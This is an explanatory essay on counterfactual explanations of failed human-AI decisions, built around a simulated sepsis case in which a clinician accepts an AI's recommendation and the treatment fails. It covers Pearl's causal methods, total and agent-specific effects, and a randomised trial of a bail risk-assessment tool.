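# What if the clinician had overridden the AI? Counterfactual explanation of failed human-AI decisions

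## The question and the tools needed to ask it

Counterfactual explanation of a failed decision is a way of analysing one recorded case that ended badly. The analyst changes a single action in the record, keeps everything that action could not have influenced, and estimates how the case would then have ended. The method rests on a theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl built around systems of equations. Researchers have recently extended it to cases where a person and an AI system decide together. These are harder to analyse than a lone doctor's mistake because each one's actions affect what the other sees and does next.

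*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At step 10, the AI recommends antibiotics with mechanical ventilation. The clinician lets the recommendation stand, and the treatment eventually fails. The paper estimates that if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and chosen antibiotics with vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the treatment would have had an 82% probability of success.

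Both options in this comparison include antibiotics, so the question is narrower than it may sound. It concerns ventilation or vasopressors, at one moment, for a simulated patient whose whole later course is already recorded. People investigating a real death would want the same kind of number, but the simulation's designers have the advantage of knowing the odds of every change in the patient's condition.

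### The simulated patient and the two decision-makers

The simulator, a very crude model of intensive care, comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), which used it with a single decision-maker. It describes a patient by four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), each at a coarse level such as low, normal or high. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. Antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation can each be on or off, which gives eight possible treatments, including no treatment. The patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and is discharged only when all four are normal and every treatment has stopped. When all these variables are visible, the simulator has 1,440 distinct states.

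*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) added the second decision-maker. In each round, the AI recommends one of the eight treatments and the clinician reviews it. The clinician can do nothing, in which case the AI's treatment goes ahead, or choose one of the eight to apply instead. Accepting the recommendation is therefore one of the clinician's nine possible actions, so an analyst can ask what a different action would have brought about.

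The clinician and the AI aim to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them sooner. When a patient dies before round 20, Triantafyllou and colleagues take the last recorded state as the outcome. The counterfactual question is then whether the patient would have avoided death at that point, which is a much weaker condition than recovery.

Two decision-makers with the same training would rarely disagree, so the designers computed the clinician's policy from the simulator's true transition probabilities (the odds of moving from one patient state to another under a given treatment) and the AI's policy from slightly altered ones. The altered probabilities overstate how often antibiotics work and understate how often vasopressors do, so the AI recommends antibiotics more often than the clinician would, and vasopressors less often.

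Even so, when the designers sampled 1,000 simulated courses of treatment to compare the policies, bad outcomes were about equally common under the AI's and the clinician's. The clinician's treatments tended to get patients discharged earlier, while the AI's tended to keep them alive without curing them by the end. At step 10 the disagreement is over vasopressors, which the AI's training led it to undervalue. That fits the pattern, though one case cannot show that the altered training produced this recommendation. By design, the clinician here has an accurate picture of the patient and the AI has a distorted one, though in a hospital the reverse might well be true.

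How often the simulated clinician overrides the AI depends on a single number, the trust parameter. The higher it is, the less often the clinician overrides, and at full trust the clinician never does. Keeping trust fixed during a simulation is a simplification, since a real clinician's trust presumably shifts with the patient, the hour and the quality of the last few recommendations. But it lets researchers compare different levels of trust and see what changes.

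### From a course of treatment to a set of equations

The usual mathematical description of a setting like this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the patient reached that state. With several decision-makers, each has a set of actions, and the next state depends on what all of them do. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the decision-makers jointly take action $a$. A starting distribution over states and a time limit, here 20 rounds, complete the description.

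Each decision-maker follows a policy, which gives the probability of every available action in every state. The clinician acts after the AI, and so responds to the AI's recommendation as well as the patient's condition. Running the process once produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states, recommendations, actions and outcome in one case.

A Markov decision process deals in odds. It can tell an inquiry how often patients in a certain state survive the next round on ventilation, but it has nothing to offer about the patient who did not, because it contains no variable for the luck of a particular case. A structural causal model supplies one. It is a set of equations that fix each variable from its direct causes and a noise variable, where the noise variable stands for the unobserved chance factors that settle what happens at that point. For the patient's state at time $t$ and the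 action of decision-maker $i$, the equations have the form

$$S_t = f(S_{t-1},\, A_{t-1},\, U^{S_t}), \qquad A_{i,t} = g_i(S_t,\, U^{A_{i,t}}).$$

The functions $f$ and $g_i$ are deterministic, and all the randomness is in the $U$ terms. Fixing every $U$ determines exactly one trajectory. Drawing the $U$s at random reproduces the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process, provided the analyst has chosen the functions properly. The probability of drawing noise that moves the patient from $s$ to $s'$ under $a$ must equal $T(s' \mid s, a)$. Whether the clinician overrides the AI on a given occasion is also partly random, with a probability that depends on the trust parameter.

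Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the noise variables are independent of one another. This assumption would fail on a real ward if, for example, a patient's pallor led the clinician to choose vasopressors and also predicted a poor outcome, but nobody recorded it. The pallor would then be part of two noise variables, so they would not be independent.

The equations give "had the clinician overridden the AI at step 10" an exact meaning. The analyst replaces the equation for the clinician's action at step 10 with the alternative treatment and leaves every other equation unchanged. In Pearl's notation, this replacement is an intervention, written $do(A := a)$. At step 11 the AI and the clinician still follow their old policies, so the clinician is no more suspicious than before, but the patient may be in a different condition.

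### What the records show and what an override would have done

Comparing patients in a large archive by the treatment they received can mislead, because doctors do not assign treatments at random. Suppose half the patients on a ward are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and each receives treatment A or B. Mildly ill patients survive 60% of the time on A and 90% on B, while severely ill patients survive 20% of the time on A and 50% on B. B is better by thirty points in both groups, but doctors give it to nine in ten severely ill patients and only one in ten mildly ill patients. As a result, B looks slightly worse in the archive, where 54% of the patients on B survive, compared with 56% of those on A.

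Giving every patient A would produce a survival rate of 40%, and giving every patient B would produce 70%. These rates can be calculated from the archive by first sorting the patients by severity. A similar calculation works in the simulator, because its records contain each patient's whole state. If the noise variables are independent, survival rates among patients in the same state match the rates that an intervention on those patients would produce. Under that assumption, complete records of a Markov decision process are enough to predict the effects of an intervention.

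The remaining gap is between intervening and asking about one case that has already happened. Oberst and Sontag describe the first as forward-looking and the second as retrospective. A doctor choosing between treatments A and B needs the forward-looking estimates. People investigating the death afterward know that this patient received A and died, which the doctor could not have known when choosing. That fact is evidence about the patient, and a counterfactual estimate has to use it.

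### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's procedure for using it has three steps, which a simple numerical example can show. The example leaves out the mixture of mild and severe cases, so all patients start in the same recorded state, with a 40% chance of survival on A and a 70% chance on B. The noise variable $U$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and can be thought of as resilience that isn't recorded in the patient's chart. The patient survives on A if $U$ exceeds 0.6, and on B if $U$ exceeds 0.3. These thresholds reproduce the two survival rates because 40% of the interval lies above 0.6 and 70% lies above 0.3.

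Now a patient receives A and dies. What would have happened on B?

Abduction comes first: the analyst works back from the record to the noise. Death on A means that $U$ was at most 0.6. Before the outcome was known $U$ could have been anything between 0 and 1; now it is uniform between 0 and 0.6. The second step, action, replaces treatment A with treatment B in the equations. Prediction then runs the altered equations on the updated noise. The patient survives on B if $U$ lies above 0.3, and so

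$$P(U > 0.3 \mid U \le 0.6) = \frac{0.6 - 0.3}{0.6} = 0.5.$$

Under this model, the patient would have survived on B with a probability of 50%. Of 100 such patients, 30 have a $U$ below 0.3 and die on either treatment, another 30 die on A but survive on B, and the remaining 40 survive on both. This patient died on A and so belongs to one of the first two groups. B would have saved 30 of those 60 patients. The survival rate on B among all 100 patients is 70%, but that figure includes the 40 who would also have survived on A.

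We can use the same model to answer the question for other records. A patient who survived on A would certainly have survived on B, and one who died on B would certainly have died on A. A patient who survived on B had a $U$ above 0.3, so the chance of surviving on A as well would have been 0.4 divided by 0.7, or about 57%.

These answers also have to agree with the forward-looking figures. If 100 patients receive A, 60 die and 40 live. Under B, half of the 60 who died would have lived, and so would all 40 survivors, which gives the 70% from the start of the example. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that the average of the counterfactual results over all the trajectories the old policy produces, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the expected reward of the new policy. A counterfactual analysis therefore splits a general success rate into answers for particular patients.

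The chance that a patient who died on treatment A would have survived on B can differ from B's general survival rate, and the size of the gap depends on how well A works. If a fraction $p$ of patients survives on A and a larger fraction $q$ on B, this threshold model puts that chance at $(q-p)/(1-p)$. If A never works, the chance is $q$, the same as B's general rate. If 65% survive on A and 70% on B, it falls to about 14%. An expert witness who quoted the 70% to an inquiry would overstate the case against the doctor by a factor of about five, because 70% is B's survival rate among all patients, not among those who died on A.

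The 50% answer depends heavily on the thresholds, which place both treatments on one scale of resilience, so that anyone who survives on A also survives on B. Other equations that fit the same 40% and 70% can give a different answer. This construction is still common. Oberst and Sontag use a threshold of this kind for outcomes with two values, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show that one can rewrite any Markov decision process with several decision-makers in a similar way, with uniform noise and a chosen ranking of each variable's possible values.

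### Replaying the case at step 10

The sepsis case needs the same procedure but has many more noise variables, with one for the patient's state in each round, one for each recommendation and one for each review. Abduction starts from the entire trajectory, including everything after step 10 up to the final failure, and finds the noise values that could have produced it. Many sets of values usually fit, so the program draws a sample of them. Triantafyllou and colleagues drew 100 for each estimated effect. For each draw, the program sets the clinician's action at step 10 to the override and runs the equations forward.

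Each replay matches the record exactly up to step 10, because the override cannot alter what came before it. A fresh simulation of a similar patient, by contrast, could differ from the record from the first round. After step 10, the replays may differ from the record and from one another. The patient, now on vasopressors, may reach a state that the recorded patient never did, and the AI applies its usual policy to that state to make its next recommendation.

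The replay does, however, carry over the luck of the later rounds. If the recorded patient deteriorated some rounds after step 10, the replay uses that as evidence about the noise in that round, just as the small example used the patient's death on A as evidence about $U$. The 82% therefore estimates how often treatment succeeds across replays of this kind, not the success rate of vasopressors in general or even among patients who look like this one at step 10.

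All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are correct, and a replay with the wrong ones can mislead badly. To demonstrate this, Oberst and Sontag generated 1,000 courses of treatment under a good policy, hid the glucose level and the diabetes from the data, and had an algorithm learn a model of the patient and a new treatment policy from the rest. They then replayed the recorded cases under the new policy. In 10% of the recorded cases, the patient had died and the replays indicated that the new policy would most likely have saved them.

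One such patient's hidden glucose readings showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The learned model did not include glucose. It predicted a quick discharge because patients whose other three signs were normal had usually gone home once treatment stopped.

The error was large on the simulator's scale, where a discharge scores +1 and a death −1. Over 100 repetitions, the learned model estimated the new policy's average score at 0.81. The true average was −0.27, while the policy that had produced the data scored 0.31. The model's estimate was still far too high when it had access to every variable (0.58 against a true −0.19), so hiding the glucose was not the only reason for the error. The data also covered only a thousand courses of treatment, which is few for so many states.

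Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this error because they use the simulator's own transition probabilities. Hospital investigators would have to estimate these probabilities from past patients' charts, which may be incomplete.

### The other meaning of "counterfactual explanation"

In machine learning, "counterfactual explanation" more often means a statement of what a model's output would have been if some inputs had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is the smallest one that yields the different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its loan example, a bank turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. The applicant can use the explanation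 to understand the decision, contest it, or do better next time.

Later work keeps this idea of an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) describes an explanation as something that tells users how to adjust a model's inputs to get the output they want. The practical worry is that this advice may stop working once the model or its data change.

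For step 10, such an explanation would identify a change in the patient's readings, perhaps a lower blood pressure, that would have made the AI recommend vasopressors. That could help someone understand the AI, but it wouldn't show whether vasopressors would have helped the patient. Wachter and colleagues state that their explanations describe what a decision depends on and require no knowledge of how the world works. If a lender treated star signs as a mark of trustworthiness, "with another birthday you would have got the loan" would be a correct explanation of the decision, even though star signs don't indicate trustworthiness.

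The override question needs that knowledge because it concerns the patient's survival, which lies outside the AI. The loan explanation holds the other variables constant, but the sepsis replay has to let everything downstream of the override change, including the blood pressure, the AI's next recommendation and the clinician's next review. Anyone with access to the bank's model can check the loan explanation by entering £45,000 and reading the result. Nobody can go back to step 10 and treat a real patient again, so the answer to the override question has to come from the equations and from what we can infer about the noise from the record.

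## The total counterfactual effect of a single override

Replaying the sepsis case gives the probability that the patient would have lived if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. To measure how much the override would have changed, the analyst subtracts what actually happened. The total counterfactual effect is the expected outcome of this case under the alternative action, minus the outcome that occurred:

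$$\mathrm{TCFE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_{do(A_{i,t} := a)} \mid \tau\,\right] - \tau(Y).$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded trajectory, $Y$ is the outcome, and $a$ is the action that replaces what decision-maker $i$ did at step $t$. The vertical bar means "given this record", so the first term averages the outcome over all the noise values that fit the record. The second term is the observed outcome, so it needs no averaging. The effect is "total" because it covers everything that follows from the new action, including the AI's later recommendations and the clinician's later reviews.

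If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the effect in a case that failed is the probability of success under the alternative, so it can't be negative. In a case that succeeded, the effect can't be positive. In the earlier example of treatments A and B, switching a patient who died on A to B has an effect of +0.5, while switching a patient who survived on B to A has an effect of about −0.43.

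A hospital that reviews only deaths will find cases where overriding the AI would have helped or made no difference, but none where it would have killed the patient, because those patients survived and the hospital doesn't review their cases. Even large effects in such reviews therefore don't show that clinicians should override more often.

### The algorithm, line by line

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate the effect with an eleven-line program. Its inputs are the structural causal model, the trajectory, the action to replace, its replacement, the outcome of interest (here, success) and the number of draws, $H$.

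- Lines 1 and 2 set two counters to zero: $h$ for the draws made so far and $c$ for the successes among them.
- Line 3 starts a loop that runs until $h$ reaches $H$.
- Line 4 draws one complete set of noise values from those that fit the trajectory. This is abduction.
- Line 5 adds one to $h$.
- Line 6 puts the alternative action into the equations, runs them on the noise values and reads off the outcome. This is action and prediction.
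- Lines 7 to 10 add one to $c$ if the outcome is a success, then go back to the start of the loop.
- Line 11 returns $c/H$, minus 1 if the recorded case succeeded and minus 0 if it failed.

In a made-up example of line 4 for a single round, a patient on ventilation moves to a bad, middling or good state with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. If the analyst ranks the states in that order, a noise value below 0.2 produces the bad state, one between 0.2 and 0.5 the middling state, and anything higher the good state. The recorded state is middling, so line 4 draws a noise value between 0.2 and 0.5.

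Suppose the probabilities on vasopressors are 10%, 20% and 70%, which moves the boundaries to 0.1 and 0.3. In line 6, a third of the draws still produce the middling state and two-thirds produce the good one. None produce the bad state, although a new patient on vasopressors would have a 10% chance of reaching it.

For the override at step 10, the recorded outcome is a failure, so line 11 subtracts 0 and the total counterfactual effect is 0.82. Each draw determines the outcome, and the patient survives in about 82% of draws and dies in the rest despite the vasopressors. The percentage therefore reflects what remains uncertain about this patient's luck given the record.

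The number of draws limits the precision of the estimate. With 100 draws and a true value near 82%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so an estimate of 78% or 86% would be unsurprising. When Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated their sepsis estimates with ten different random seeds, the results varied very little. More draws would reduce this sampling error, but not any error caused by wrong equations.

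### Overriding, different advice and no advice

An investigator who asks what would have happened "without the AI's advice" could mean several things. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, offer a notation that distinguishes them: $Z$ is whether the human sees a recommendation, $A$ is what the AI recommends and $D$ is what the human decides.

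The 82% comes from changing $D$ to antibiotics with vasopressors, regardless of what the AI recommended or what the clinician was inclined to do at the time. The AI had recommended one of eight treatments, so the clinician could have overridden it with any of the other seven, each with its own effect. The question of what would have happened had the clinician overridden the AI therefore has no single answer until the analyst specifies the treatment or works out which one this clinician would have picked.

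If we change $A$, the AI recommends vasopressors at step 10 and the clinician reviews the recommendation as usual. In replays where the clinician accepts it, the patient receives the same treatment and has the same outcome as under the override. In other replays, the clinician may choose a different treatment.

Triantafyllou and colleagues warn against judging an AI by the total effect of changing its recommendation. A different recommendation may have a large effect because it prompts a better response from the clinician, even if the recommended treatment is no better for the patient. For example, if the AI had recommended stopping all treatment, and the alarmed clinician had taken over and given vasopressors, the total effect of that terrible recommendation would be large and positive.

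Changing the advice sometimes has the same effect as changing the action. In another experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model directs two software agents that collect coloured objects on a grid for points. Both agents fetched pink objects in the recorded run, which scored 183.2 points. The researchers first made one agent ignore its instruction and pick up a green object. In a separate replay, they made the language model instruct that agent to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same because this agent follows the language model's instructions. The two effects could differ for a clinician who reviews each recommendation and may not follow it.

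Changing $Z$ means that the clinician sees no recommendation. The sepsis simulator has no setting for this, since its AI always recommends something, and "no treatment" is still a recommendation. The analyst would have to add an equation for how the clinician decides alone. That equation could reuse the simulated clinician's existing policy for choosing treatments when overriding, but real clinicians may work differently without advice, perhaps by ordering another test or calling a colleague. The analyst would also have to decide whether to remove the recommendation for one round or for the rest of the case.

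### What a trial of AI advice measures

A randomised trial can show how people decide with and without advice. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe is the first real-world trial of this kind for risk scores in criminal courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

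Court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors couldn't influence them, so the split was close to random. The analysis uses preliminary data on 1,891 cases from the first year of a 30-month trial.

The assessment made little difference overall. The judge granted signature bonds in 74.4% of cases with the assessment and 74.8% without it. With the assessment, 29.7% of arrestees missed a court date, compared with 29.3% without it. For new crimes the figures were 27.3% and 28.0%, and for violent crimes 6.3% and 5.2%.

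Ben-Michael and colleagues returned to this trial and compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, which exist for every case whether or not the judge saw them. Decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and in 69.9% when the judge hadn't. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, so a judge or clinician who acts as the AI recommends has not necessarily been influenced by it.

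The counts also show that advice can change decisions without changing the overall release rate. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 52% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 43% without seeing it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge granted one in 89% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 85% without. The extra bail decisions and the extra releases roughly cancelled out. Effects may also have offset each other between men and women. Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk scores.

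It is harder to tell whether the advice made the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge grants a signature bond to someone who would behave well on one, or requires cash from someone who wouldn't. But nobody observes how the people who had to post cash would have behaved on a signature bond.

Randomisation gets around this problem. The judge makes two kinds of mistake: releasing people who then cause trouble, and requiring cash from people who would have been fine. The trial records the first directly. The second equals the share of all arrestees who would have been fine on a signature bond, minus the share who were released on one and were fine. Nobody knows how many arrestees would have been fine, but random assignment makes their share the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's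 error rate from the other's.

Consider missed court dates. With the assessment, 221 of 948 people received a signature bond and missed a date, while 484 received one and missed none. Without it, the figures were 218 and 487 of 943. The difference in error rates is

$$\frac{221-484}{948} - \frac{218-487}{943} \approx 0.008,$$

or less than one percentage point more mistakes with the assessment, well within what chance would produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used a slightly updated version of the data, also found no significant improvement. The calculation requires that the recommendation affect arrestees only through the judge's decision, which would fail if the judge told people their scores and they changed their behaviour as a result.

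They also asked how the tool would have done without a judge. No group in the trial had its bail set by the tool alone, so they could calculate only upper and lower limits on the difference between the tool's performance and the judge's. Those limits were narrow enough to show that the tool would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent crimes. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

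A sepsis trial with this design would vary $Z$ and measure the average effect of showing recommendations, including to clinicians whose patients recovered. The 82% concerns a change in $D$ for one patient and takes into account that this patient's treatment failed. Even for the same change of treatment, a trial and a replay give different numbers. In the earlier example, switching from A to B has an effect of 0.5 for a patient who died on A, but a large trial would find the average effect of 0.3, which is the difference between the two survival rates.

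### Finding the step that mattered

Investigators don't know in advance that they should look at step 10. The simplest way to find it is to test every possible single change. In each of the 20 rounds, the AI could have made any of seven other recommendations and the clinician could have taken any of eight other actions, which makes 300 changes. At 100 draws each, the program has to replay the case 30,000 times.

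Triantafyllou and colleagues ran this search on 600 failed courses of treatment and kept every change with an effect of at least 0.8. They found 8,728, or more than 14 per failed case on average. Some of these must be near-duplicates, since the AI recommending vasopressors and the clinician choosing them can lead to the same treatment. But the average suggests that the override at step 10 may be only one of many changes with a large effect in its own case. Its large effect shows that changing this action would probably have saved the patient, but not that the outcome depended on this action alone.

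Searching through many estimates also tends to pick out the ones that are too high by luck. If the true probability that a change would have saved the patient is 75%, 100 draws will give 80 or more successes about one time in seven. Investigators can correct for this with little extra computation by re-estimating the effect of each selected change with fresh draws.

A search over single changes can also miss a failure that only two or three changes together would have prevented. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, look for the best sequence of actions that differs from the record in at most $k$ places. They applied their method to the intensive-care records of 15,992 sepsis patients, divided into four-hour steps. At each step the clinician, working without AI, chose among five levels of vasopressors and five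 levels of intravenous fluids. They measured the outcome by summing the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure on which lower is better, over time.

With 12 steps and three changes allowed, there are more than three million sequences to consider. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. They assume that patients in similar conditions, given the same treatment and the same noise, will move to similar conditions. This lets them calculate the best result that any partly completed sequence could still reach. Their search follows the most promising sequences first and is still guaranteed to find the best one. In their tests, the search took about as much work as checking 7,000 sequences.

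With three changes allowed, the best sequence improved the median patient's total score by only 5%. The authors conclude that clinicians had treated most patients almost as well as possible, even in hindsight. That may be right, but the improvement would also look small if the model underestimated how strongly patients respond to treatment. The model also assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the patient's progress.

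For 176 patients, about 1% of the total, the method found a treatment sequence at least 15% better than the recorded one. One of these patients would apparently have done about 20% better with more fluids early on and vasopressors instead of some later fluids. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez call this example anecdotal and suggest that experts examine such cases more closely. Selecting cases for review seems a good use of the method, because a wrong estimate would then waste some of an expert's time but not get a colleague blamed.

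These replays also keep every action as recorded, apart from the $k$ changes, so a patient who has started to recover still gets the drugs chosen for the sicker patient in the record. In the replay of step 10, by contrast, the AI and the clinician respond to the patient's new condition. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, criticise an earlier version of the method on this point, because the recorded action may make little sense once the patient is in a different state.

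### How long the patient has to survive

Triantafyllou and colleagues ask only whether the patient would have avoided death at the recorded moment. A patient who died in round 14 therefore counts as having avoided death if they are alive in round 14 of the replay, even if they would have died in round 15.

The chance of being alive in round 14 could be much higher than the chance of surviving all 20 rounds. Suppose, for illustration, that an override gives a patient an 82% chance of being alive in round 14 and a 95% chance of surviving each of the remaining six rounds after that. The patient's chance of reaching round 20 would be about 60%. Someone who hears that an override "would have saved the patient with a probability of 82%" will probably not expect that the patient might still die the next day.

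How long a patient must survive to count as a success also varies from case to case. After an override at step 10, a patient whose recorded death came in round 11 needs to survive only briefly, while one whose recorded death came in round 19 needs to survive much longer. Investigators therefore need to check when each patient died before comparing the effects in two cases.

They could instead have the program continue every replay to round 20, but the record stops at the patient's death and contains no evidence about the noise in later rounds. In those rounds, the replay is an ordinary forecast, with the same odds for this patient as for any other in the same state.

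### When the replay leaves the record behind

A replay can turn into an ordinary forecast well before the recorded death. Kazemi and colleagues show how this happens in the Gumbel-max model, the version of the equations that Oberst and Sontag introduced. In that model, each possible next state has its own noise value. When the record shows that the patient moved to one state, the analyst learns something about the noise for that state and for the others the patient could have reached, but nothing about the noise for states that were out of reach.

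If the replayed patient's condition differs so much from the recorded patient's that the two have no possible next states in common in that round, the replay has to use the ordinary transition probabilities. Kazemi and colleagues call the result interventional rather than counterfactual because it no longer depends on what happened to this particular patient.

They propose limiting the search to replays on which the record keeps some influence. The strictest version requires the next states available to the replayed and recorded patients to overlap in every round. Looser versions require an overlap at some point within the next $k$ rounds. They tested the idea on the sepsis simulator with ten-round courses of treatment. When the recorded patient did poorly but survived, requiring an overlap within three rounds still allowed the best possible policy. When the recorded patient died, the search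 found better outcomes only after they loosened the requirement much further. Avoiding an early death usually meant changing the first few treatments, which took the patient far from the recorded course.

This is awkward for inquiries, which usually begin with a death. Investigators most want a counterfactual answer for the patients whose records may contain the least evidence for one.

The 82% doesn't come from a Gumbel-max model, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. The equations behind the 82% use a single noise value for the patient's state in each round. If that value was low in the record, it stays low in the replay whatever the patient's condition, so the record nearly always has some influence. But this influence depends on how the analyst ranked the states. The ranking equates bad luck for a patient with low blood pressure on a ventilator with bad luck for a patient with normal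 blood pressure on vasopressors. That is easier to believe just after the override, when the patient's recorded and replayed states are still similar, than ten rounds later.

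## The part of the effect that runs through the other decision-maker

If the AI recommended stopping all treatment, the alarmed clinician might take over and the patient might do better. An inquiry that relied on the total counterfactual effect could therefore fault the AI for not making that terrible recommendation. The inquiry needs to know how much of the effect comes from the recommended treatment and how much from the clinician's reaction.

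In the sepsis simulator, the AI's recommendation can affect the patient in two ways. It becomes the treatment if the clinician does not override it, and it can change what the clinician does, either immediately or in later rounds when the patient's condition has changed.

Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced agent-specific effects to separate the two routes. An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that passes through the later actions of one or more chosen decision-makers. If the analyst changes a recommendation, the clinician-specific effect is the part that passes through the clinician's later actions. If the analyst changes a clinician's action, such as the one at step 10, the AI-specific effect is the part that passes through the AI's later recommendations.

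### Showing the clinician one treatment and giving another

Suppose a case lasts one round, in which the AI recommends antibiotics, the clinician accepts, and the patient dies. The analyst wants to know how a recommendation of no treatment would have affected the outcome through the clinician alone. In the equations, the clinician sees "no treatment", but the patient still gets antibiotics if the clinician accepts.

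If the alarmed clinician overrides the AI and gives vasopressors, and the patient lives, the clinician-specific effect is 1. If the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation, the patient gets antibiotics and dies as before, so the effect is 0.

For this to work, the analyst has to carry over the clinician's decision to accept, not the resulting treatment. Otherwise, a clinician who simply accepted a better recommendation would get credit for it.

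The idea predates its use with AI. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. To find the part of the drug's effect that comes from the aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug.

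If every patient takes the same fixed dose of aspirin, the aspirin can no longer vary with the drug, so only the drug's direct effect remains. The part of the effect that comes from the aspirin can't be isolated this way, because no variable can be held constant to block the direct effect.

Pearl's general version is the path-specific effect. The analyst draws the variables as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and chooses some of the paths through it. Variables respond to the alternative action along the chosen paths and to the original action along all the others. The calculation combines two worlds, one for each action, which is enough for a single round of treatment.

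### Adding a third world

Over several rounds, the clinician responds to the patient's condition as well as to the recommendations, and the AI responds to the results of the clinician's treatments. An agent-specific effect therefore needs three worlds, all with the same noise values:

- In the alternative world, one decision-maker takes the alternative action and both respond to its consequences as usual.
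- The recorded world is what actually happened.
- In the mixed world, the recorded action stays in place. From then on, the chosen decision-maker does whatever they would have done in the alternative world, and everyone else acts as recorded.

The agent-specific effect is the expected outcome in the mixed world minus the recorded outcome:

$$\mathrm{ASE}^{N} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_{do(I)} \mid \tau\,\right] - \tau(Y),$$

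$$I = \{A_{j,t'} := A_{j,t'[a]}\}_{j \in N} \,\cup\, \{A_{j,t'} := \tau(A_{j,t'})\}_{j \notin N}.$$

Here $N$ is the chosen decision-maker or group, and $A_{j,t'[a]}$ is what decision-maker $j$ would do at time $t'$ in the alternative world, after action $a$. The set $I$ contains every action after the changed one, including the clinician's review in the same round. It doesn't contain the patient's condition, which follows from the equations and responds to the treatments the mixture produces.

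If the recorded patient died, the agent-specific effect is the probability that the patient lives in the mixed world. To estimate it, the program needs two replays for each draw of the noise, but none of the recorded world. In the first replay, it runs the alternative action and saves what the chosen decision-maker does afterwards. In the second, it restores the recorded action, inserts those later actions and runs the equations again.

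In the mixed world used for the AI-specific effect of the override at step 10, the clinician would accept antibiotics and ventilation, as in the record. The AI would then make the recommendations it would have made if the patient had received vasopressors instead. The clinician's later reviews would stay as they were.

No hospital could run such an experiment, because the AI would be making recommendations for a patient in a different condition from the actual patient. Even the aspirin example has this problem. Pearl points out that to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug, one would have to treat that patient, who would then no longer be untreated. The mixed world exists only in the equations, so any number calculated from it depends on them.

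### A case over two rounds

A made-up case with two rounds shows what the extra world adds. The clinician takes over only when the patient is critical, whatever the AI recommends. In the record, the AI recommends antibiotics in both rounds, the clinician accepts both times, and the patient slowly weakens and dies without looking critical between the rounds. The analyst changes the first recommendation to no treatment.

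| | Alternative world | Recorded world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, round 1 | No treatment | Antibiotics | Antibiotics |
| Clinician, round 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, as in the alternative world |
| Patient after round 1 | Critical | Weaker, not critical | Weaker, not critical |
| AI, round 2 | Antibiotics | Antibiotics | Antibiotics, as recorded |
| Clinician, round 2 | Overrides with vasopressors | Accepts | Overrides with vasopressors, as in the alternative world |
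| Outcome | Lives | Dies | Lives |

Recommending no treatment has a total effect of 1. It would have saved the patient by making them ill enough for the clinician to notice. In the mixed world, the patient receives antibiotics in round 1, as recorded, and the clinician still gives vasopressors in round 2. If vasopressors work at that stage, the patient lives and the clinician-specific effect is also 1, which means the clinician could have saved this patient without any change to the AI's recommendations.

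In symbols, let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the patient's condition before each round, $A_0$ and $A_1$ the AI's recorded recommendations, and $H_0^{\text{alt}}$ and $H_1^{\text{alt}}$ the clinician's actions in the alternative world. The mixed world is then

$$S_1^{\text{mix}} = f(S_0, A_0, H_0^{\text{alt}}, U^{S_1}), \qquad Y^{\text{mix}} = f(S_1^{\text{mix}}, A_1, H_1^{\text{alt}}, U^{Y}).$$

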